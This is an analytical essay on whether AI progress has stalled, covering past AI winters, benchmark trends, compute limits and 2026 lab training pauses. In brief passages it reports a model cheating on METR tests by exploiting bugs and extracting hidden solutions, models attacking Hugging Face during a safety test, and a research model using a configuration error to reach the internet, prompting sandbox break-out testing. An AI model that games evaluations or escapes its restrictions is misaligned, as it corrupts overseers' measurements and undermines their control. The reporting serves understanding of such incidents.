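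These losses are easy to overlook because researchers moved towards work that suited the new hardware. The transformer displaced the LSTM partly because it can process all the words of a training text at once. The fields that flourished after 2004 are mostly those whose calculations could run in parallel, so judging the shift to parallel hardware by those fields makes the losses look small.

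## Plateaus announced in AI, and what followed

Neural networks suited parallel chips, which partly explains why AI improved so quickly while single processors barely did. But informed people have announced plateaus in AI itself since the 1970s. Some had seen research funding disappear, some had seen one method reach its limits, and others thought AI systems had stopped improving. These don't always happen together, since systems can keep improving after a funding cut and a new method can replace one that has failed.

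### The funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced the "major impact" promised earlier.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences and a 20-step problem has 10²⁰. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further, so success on a toy problem was little evidence that a program could solve a real one.

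Britain stopped supporting AI research at most universities, and large-scale funding didn't return until 1983. American funding also shrank. A 1969 law had required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use, and its research agency, DARPA, moved money away from open-ended AI work. In 1976 DARPA ended a five-year speech recognition programme, even though Harpy, a system with a 1,011-word vocabulary, had met most of the targets.

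Lighthill was right that methods which worked on small problems would not simply grow into general intelligence, but he was less reliable about how far search could go. He found the results in computer chess discouraging because masters still beat the best programs easily. In 1983 the machine Belle earned the American title of master, in 1988 Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. These machines still relied on search. Each extra move of lookahead took several times as much computation, but hardware and search methods improved fast enough to make deeper searches possible.

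Much of the funding that returned in the early 1980s went to expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules written by human specialists. One, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by some estimates saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, AI researchers who remembered the earlier cuts, warned that expectations were out of control and that an "AI winter" would follow.

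A downturn in AI began in 1987, when the market for computers specialised in AI programs collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same software. DARPA cut its AI budget again. Companies found that systems built on large sets of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

Minsky and Schank predicted the collapse correctly, and critics of expert systems were right that hand-written rules were a poor route to general intelligence. But only expert systems and their market stalled. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s.

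Progress in chess and handwriting recognition doesn't prove that all of AI kept improving. Few other abilities have a continuous record for this period, and progress in understanding ordinary language, for example, may well have been close to flat. The cuts probably also delayed research in ways that nobody can now measure.

### Speech recognition before deep learning

Speech recognition has a better record, and it contains a real plateau. Researchers measure errors with the word error rate:

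WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words spoken, S is the number the system replaced with wrong words, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added.

In his 2010 essay *Rest in Peas*, the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had plateaued in 2001 at about 80%, far below human accuracy. He was largely right about the evidence, since errors on recorded telephone conversations had fallen quickly in the 1990s and then much more slowly. But part of the apparent plateau was due to missing data, because the American government stopped its regular tests on English telephone calls in the mid-2000s.

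A year after the essay, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft put a deep neural network into a standard speech recogniser. On one set of telephone conversations, the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% with the same 309 hours of training speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 17.1%. By 2016, Microsoft had reached 5.9%, about the same as the professional transcribers it tested on those recordings.

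Researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the 1980s, but lacked the data and computing power to make large ones work. The field had instead improved an older method until further gains were small and hard to achieve, so measured ability nearly stalled. A forecaster who in 2001 expected the rapid progress of the 1990s to continue would have been wrong for most of a decade, and one who in 2010 expected the plateau to continue would have been wrong almost at once.

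### Gary Marcus and the wall

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law had, and that AI might already be running into limits. He also argued that the laws measured the wrong thing, because better prediction of the next word was not "genuine comprehension". He cited Google research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

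Later that month, DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, which scored about 68% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from a previous best of 60%. A year later GPT-4 scored 86%. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 also appeared within weeks of the article. At least on tests like these, neither the method nor measured ability stalled in 2022.

Marcus was right about a weakness that larger models did not remove. GPT-4 still invented facts and sources, and people still often complain that AI agents are unreliable. He now describes the article's claim more narrowly. In May 2026, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused some alarm, he wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the article had been about "the limits of pure scaling". He attributes much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and counts this as a vindication.

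The tools matter, and AI companies have added a good deal to plain scaling. But "pure scaling has limits" is much easier to defend than the article's title, and few readers in 2022 would have thought the title allowed for the progress that followed. The tools also can't explain all of that progress, because OpenAI's models have recently become much better at predicting text without using tools.

### The late-2024 reports about larger training runs

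In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling, told Reuters that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

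OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model was expensive and did worse than smaller reasoning models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew it from the company's API within five months.

Outsiders could say little more about pretraining until late 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It gave the company's scores for log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error that the scaling laws describe, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) was equivalent to a choice among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely tokens. A score of 0.8 is equivalent to a choice among about 2.2.

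The timing of the gains supports the late-2024 reports. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in 2026. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a score similar to that of GPT-5.5, so the larger training run did produce better predictions. People were disappointed by how little those predictions added to the model's usefulness for the price.

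These figures may be unreliable because the test is a sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. Suppose a passage takes 250 tokens under the old system and GPT-4 scores 0.91 per token, for a total of 227.5. If the new system needs only 230 tokens, a model that predicts the passage exactly as well will score 0.99 per token, which looks worse. Correcting for this would reveal some hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

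If the curve is roughly right, the reports described a real plateau in one method at one company that lasted about a year after they appeared. But they were a poor guide to models' abilities, because o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, came out a month later with a time horizon of about 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. Most of the gains in the following year came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. OpenAI attributes the renewed pretraining gains mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to AI's help with the research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

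### The reception of GPT-5

Altman introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, the system that chose between its fast and slow models broke down, and many users got worse answers than they should have. Others missed the friendlier manner of the previous model. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. He argued that companies had turned to refining their models because larger ones had disappointed, and that refinement might bring only modest gains.

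Newport's account of what the companies were doing fits OpenAI's later figures well. GPT-5's base model was not much better at prediction than GPT-4's, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's reception therefore wasn't evidence that another large increase in training compute would fail, because OpenAI hadn't tried one.

His fears about refinement have held up less well. GPT-5 could finish tasks that take people about three hours, compared with about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. That implies a doubling time of between five and six months, shorter than the seven months METR first reported. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, this time horizon rose about 45-fold in 29 months, but the step looked small because OpenAI had released so many models in between. By Lee's figures, the time horizon doubled again by December, when OpenAI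 released GPT-5.2, and once more by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Funding hadn't stalled either, and AI companies later spent far more. The critics were right that one product fell short of its publicity, but some of them concluded too much about the whole field from it.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index since GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no plateau since then. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. Scores rose about 16 points a year between those two models, compared with about 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian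 technology site.

Anthropic's index may be rising faster still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 study of the company found its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more remarkable than it is.

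Time horizons have become harder to estimate. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) expanded the set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the older results. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was still very wide, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks and METR had few tasks hard enough to find its limit.

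GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem by cheating, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts these attempts, and that METR considers none of these figures reliable. The top of the range is about 24 times the bottom, or four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress, so these figures could not rule out a halt that had lasted a year.

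Marcus points out that even Mythos would have plenty of METR's tasks left to master if it had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. In late 2025, someone could have used METR's test to report either a record or a plateau, depending on the success rate they chose. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, but its horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

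METR's November 2026 update still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, so sceptics have a stronger argument when they question what these tests measure than when they claim progress has plateaued.

### What a time horizon measures

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. A computer has to score METR's tasks, so they leave little room for judgement. None involves working with other people or programs, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR itself lists most of these differences from real work.

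In another METR experiment, a randomised trial in 2025, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. By early 2026, METR estimated a speed-up of about 20%, according to The Indian Express. This improvement is consistent with the rising time horizons, but the gain was far smaller than one would expect from the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis accepts METR's tasks and asks whether human time is a good measure of their difficulty. METR's method assumes that the chance p that a model completes a task depends on the human time t as follows:

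log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β determines how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). In this formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replace log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which can be steep in some places and flat in others but can never fall. They fit the same curve to all 26 AI systems, using the results on METR's 228 tasks to determine its shape.

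The result is the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A system with a horizon of 15 minutes is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a horizon of 4 minutes, whatever the length of the task. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on those. Their estimates were more accurate than the standard ones on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie in or near the flat stretch.

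This casts more doubt on what the chart measures than on its shape. When the two statisticians plotted ability (α) and rescaled it, the points almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. METR's straight line may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks the length of tasks AI can do.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end. Another flat stretch could make a small gain in ability look like a huge jump, while a steep one could make time horizons seem to plateau even if ability kept rising at the old rate. Outside software, the time a task takes people may not be a useful guide at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and the other on a wide range of paid work, in which it predicted AI success poorly.

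### Whether ability has equal units

Lewis's argument about vertical axes depends on the claim that AI ability, unlike length, has no scale with equal units. Nobody can show that a rise from 120 to 130 on the Epoch index adds as much ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

The basic formula behind tests of this kind shows the difficulty. If a system's ability is a and a task's difficulty is d, its chance of success is

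p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

If A = e^a and D = e^d, the same chance is p = A/(A + D), so the two scales give identical predictions for every test. But when a rises by one point each year, A grows 2.7-fold. The data therefore can't determine whether ability grew steadily or exponentially.

Equal steps on the first scale are meaningful because each one multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and players find them useful. That is a good reason to keep publishing the index, but it doesn't make the steps equal in scientific or economic value, which is usually what people care about when they ask whether AI is slowing down.

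Even METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before depends on the scale of the index. Another scale that fits the tests equally well could give a larger or smaller ratio.

### Ramez Naam's comparison with internal work

In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark results with the work AI agents do inside OpenAI and Google. He converted Epoch index scores into METR-style time horizons, because METR hadn't measured the newest models. For the models the companies were using, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, the horizons were more than 110 times too long.

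Naam's larger ratio for OpenAI, 133, compares the company's internal work with the best converted score in the industry. His equivalent ratio for Google is 177, which implies an internal horizon of about nine minutes. If he used the same internal figures in both comparisons, the matched benchmark horizons were between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published that month, has enough data to roughly check his 12-minute figure. It groups tasks into bands by estimated human time and reports how often agents completed them alone. The last two rows of the table show the results of fitting METR's formula to those rates, using each band's geometric midpoint as the task length.

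| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's, so his comparison reflects an ordinary reading of OpenAI's data. The slow growth at 80% success is also consistent with his claim that internal work is falling further behind the extrapolations. But at 50% success, the doubling time in the same data is only slightly longer than METR's recent four months.

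The 80% estimates are also fragile, because they are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied horizon would be 26 minutes and would have doubled in about seven months. The results in these bands support a large gap between benchmarks and internal work, but don't establish that the gap is growing quickly.

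Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, which is a fair worry about any conversion. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and has removed much of METR's evidence.

The third objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks access to something it needs. This matters a great deal at a high success rate, because if one task in five were impossible, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 80%. Removing those tasks from OpenAI's October figures would raise the implied horizon from 16 to about 44 minutes, which would still leave most of a 33-fold gap.

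The gap also has causes that have little to do with a plateau. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and the company warned, according to iXBT, that this choice may change as the models improve. Success rates will understate the improvement if people give harder work to better models, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. The times people would need for the internal work are also estimates, while METR timed people on most of its tasks and counted only their successful attempts.

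Agents' results depend so heavily on the kind of work that no single time horizon describes them all well. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October the success rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

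Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, finds that AI has not significantly sped up the AI research process as a whole, although it has automated some parts. This fits Naam's view that agents are less useful in practice than on benchmarks. But the finding concerns the speed of research, so it doesn't confirm his figure of 41.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, internal work would still follow the benchmark trend, but about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Internal work would plateau only if its success rates stopped rising, and at OpenAI they roughly doubled or more in seven months.

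METR has also tested agents on open-ended work, where they can keep improving a result rather than simply pass or fail. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the highly refined NanoGPT program. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than people*, human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain, much of it on ideas that fail. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. Of the 2026 models, GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

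## What could stop AI progress suddenly

When other technologies stopped improving abruptly, the cause was usually a political decision or a collapse in demand. Whether AI could stop in the same way depends on what drives its progress. Researchers usually name four inputs: the compute used to train models, algorithms that use that compute more efficiently, training data, and inference compute, which finished models use when they run.

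*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects recent estimates of how fast these inputs are growing.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold since 2010, with few figures after 2024 |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 10-fold |
| Data | No reliable estimate |
| Inference compute used for research | No reliable estimate |

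The range for algorithms is wide partly because the estimates cover different things. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found a 3-fold yearly gain for pretraining, while Anson Ho's 2026 estimate of 10-fold covers the whole training process. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain for pretraining at 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. AI companies publish very little about their data or inference. One of the few hints came in July 2026, when OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

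### If computing power stopped growing

Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold. Growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale, so the share that comes from better algorithms is

ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41

If developers could get no more compute from tomorrow, effective compute would keep growing, but at about 40% of its current rate. The table repeats the calculation for other efficiency estimates. The last column assumes that time horizons follow effective compute and currently double every four months.

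| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of the old rate left | New doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20% | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold | 36% | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 41% | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 59% | 7 months |

All of these figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without more compute. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. According to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments.

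Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the case in which experimental compute is the only thing holding back the search for better algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The constant β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up the search. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so do the growth rates of efficiency and time horizons. If compute stops growing, efficiency and time horizons eventually stop growing too.

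AI progress could still take years to stop after compute was frozen. If β and λ are both 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount to efficiency every year. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would rise 2.1-fold in the first year after the freeze. After five years it would have risen 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold if the tripling had continued. The growth rate of effective compute would fall immediately to 41% of its old level, then to 19% after one year and 9% after three.

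To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with some flattening at the top. This supports the assumption that more compute brings steady returns, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

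They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implied. These predictions assume a fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in time horizons, which the researchers estimated from data up to 2025. Time horizons have since gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. If compute growth has not sped up as much, something else is now contributing more, and a compute slowdown might delay progress less than the model predicts.

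Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give other reasons for doubt in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson concede that each new scale of compute may have made new, easy discoveries available, which a freeze would prevent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which makes this a serious worry.

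### Power, chips, data and money

Electricity is the limit people mention most. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, the number of operations per watt rose by about 30% a year. If the total capacity of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, their electricity use must grow about 2.5-fold a year. A company using one gigawatt today and growing at that pace would need about 100 gigawatts in five years, or roughly a fifth of the average electricity use of the United States.

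Growth at that pace can't last long, but a power shortage would probably slow it gradually. New data centres would have to wait for generators and grid connections, while existing ones kept running. Local opposition has a similar effect. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers can often build elsewhere, although that takes time.

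Chips could run short much more suddenly. TSMC makes its advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could stop most deliveries within weeks. AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so if deliveries stopped for a year, AI companies would end up with less than a third of the capacity they had expected.

AI companies would still have the chips they already owned, so the result would be close to the compute freeze in the worked example. They could also move chips from serving customers to research, which would help for a while but reduce their revenue. If the shortage lasted for years, chips would fail and total capacity would shrink.

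Data is harder to assess because nobody knows how much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of it does. Filtering poor text out of training data is probably a one-time gain, but companies can keep creating new exercises for models, and AI systems can increasingly help with this. Ho and colleagues are less worried because they find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Either way, companies would keep the data they have, so a shortage should affect progress slowly. A court ruling that banned training on copyrighted text would affect it faster.

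Money could also run short quickly. The computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, so spending on chips would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep total capacity on trend. If companies spent $500 billion on AI chips in one year, they would need to spend about $8 trillion three years later, about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending growth will have to slow well before then.

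That limit is predictable, but investors could lose confidence long before companies reach it. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. OpenAI's revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, according to investor figures reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), but the shares fell below their offer price within about a week.

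If investors withdrew, orders for chips could collapse as quickly as orders for American reactors did in the 1970s. The installed chips would keep working, and other companies could buy them if their owners went out of business. Compute would stop growing, and AI would improve more slowly. The slowdown could be worse than if compute alone stopped growing, because companies short of money would also lay off researchers and run fewer experiments.

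### The rising cost of reasoning

Compute could also keep growing while companies got less and less from it. Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this was about to happen with reinforcement learning, the method companies used to create reasoning models. It trains a model by trial and error, rewarding correct answers.

Ord started from OpenAI's charts of o1's results on a mathematics test. Giving the model 100 times as much inference compute, to think for longer, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He then combined these figures with older estimates of how training compares with inference. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and he estimated that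 a similar step through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that companies had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their training costs. Another million-fold increase would cost about a million times as much, which nobody can afford.

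Companies can still let models think for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for better training only once.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but his slopes come from a few charts, some of which have no numbers on the compute axis. More efficient reinforcement learning could also change those slopes. In the year after he wrote, progress did not slow on tasks computers can check, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again. His argument is a good reason to expect this source of progress to become expensive, but other sources can make up for it. Even if they didn't, costs would rise with each increase in scale, so progress would probably slow over several generations of models.

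### Learning from real work

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss agents that book travel. To become reliable, such an agent has to come across the unusual problems that arise in real bookings, and Narayanan thinks much of this learning must happen inside real organisations. Companies have to wait for these problems to occur, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

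The consequences of mistakes matter too. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a research tool only writes a report, while a shopping agent can spend someone's money on the wrong thing.

Cotra replies that AI systems might need only a few real examples of each task if they can learn from games, programming and simulations how to pick up new tasks quickly. Companies can collect huge amounts of data from these sources. Narayanan agrees that strong evidence of such learning would count against his speed limit. He would also find it very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. At the time, he saw no sign that more compute alone would make agents that reliable.

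Cotra also asked whether he would change his mind if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems running teams and handling large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence. The records companies have published since fall well short of that. Naam describes an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's AI research tasks but completes none entirely on its own. At OpenAI, models succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

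Narayanan's limit is unlikely to cause a sudden halt, because companies gain experience of real tasks as more people use their systems. It could still make AI's usefulness grow slowly while its test scores rise quickly. It should matter least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company did this because its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July, and because there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

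OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release, and 刘 reports that it lasted two weeks. Some of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

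Some of those safeguards use resources for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Some commenters suspected that a company could also use safety to explain a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI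 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all AI progress had stopped on those days, which it did not, time horizons that double every four months would now be about 13% shorter. METR's measurements are much too imprecise to detect that.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety requirements, but this did not stop it from releasing better models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that it then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

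On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this was a precaution and not a response to an incident. Smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security.

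Anthropic has suspended public releases of new frontier models, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

In early December 2026, neither company had stopped AI development altogether. OpenAI was training and releasing models, and Anthropic was still doing research. Six weeks is about a third of the recent doubling time, and a delay in pretraining may have no visible effect until the next model comes out. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

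A longer stop is possible. Employees at both companies have discussed whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, according to Axios interviews described by Exame. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei thinks voluntary measures won't be enough and wants legal rules, including a power for regulators to ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

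A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, which limits how long a voluntary pause is likely to last. A government could order every company in its jurisdiction to stop at once, but the whole field would halt only if other governments did the same. After a short ban, research could restart quickly because the chips and researchers would still be there. If the ban lasted for years, teams would break up and suppliers would close, as they did after the Apollo programme.

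### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI progress could also accelerate if AI systems did more of the research themselves. Eth and Davidson imagine AI doing all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

They measure the balance between these two effects with r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Each doubling of software then takes

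2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows down. If r is above 1, it speeds up. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Forethought cites estimates of r for several kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for image recognition. Eth and Davidson first estimate that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software in general, partly because the available figures leave out some kinds of improvement. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments.

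The pace of progress would vary greatly across that range. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the formula fits infinitely many of them into three and a half months, though real progress would reach some physical limit first. Even below the threshold, progress could be fast for a while. At an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

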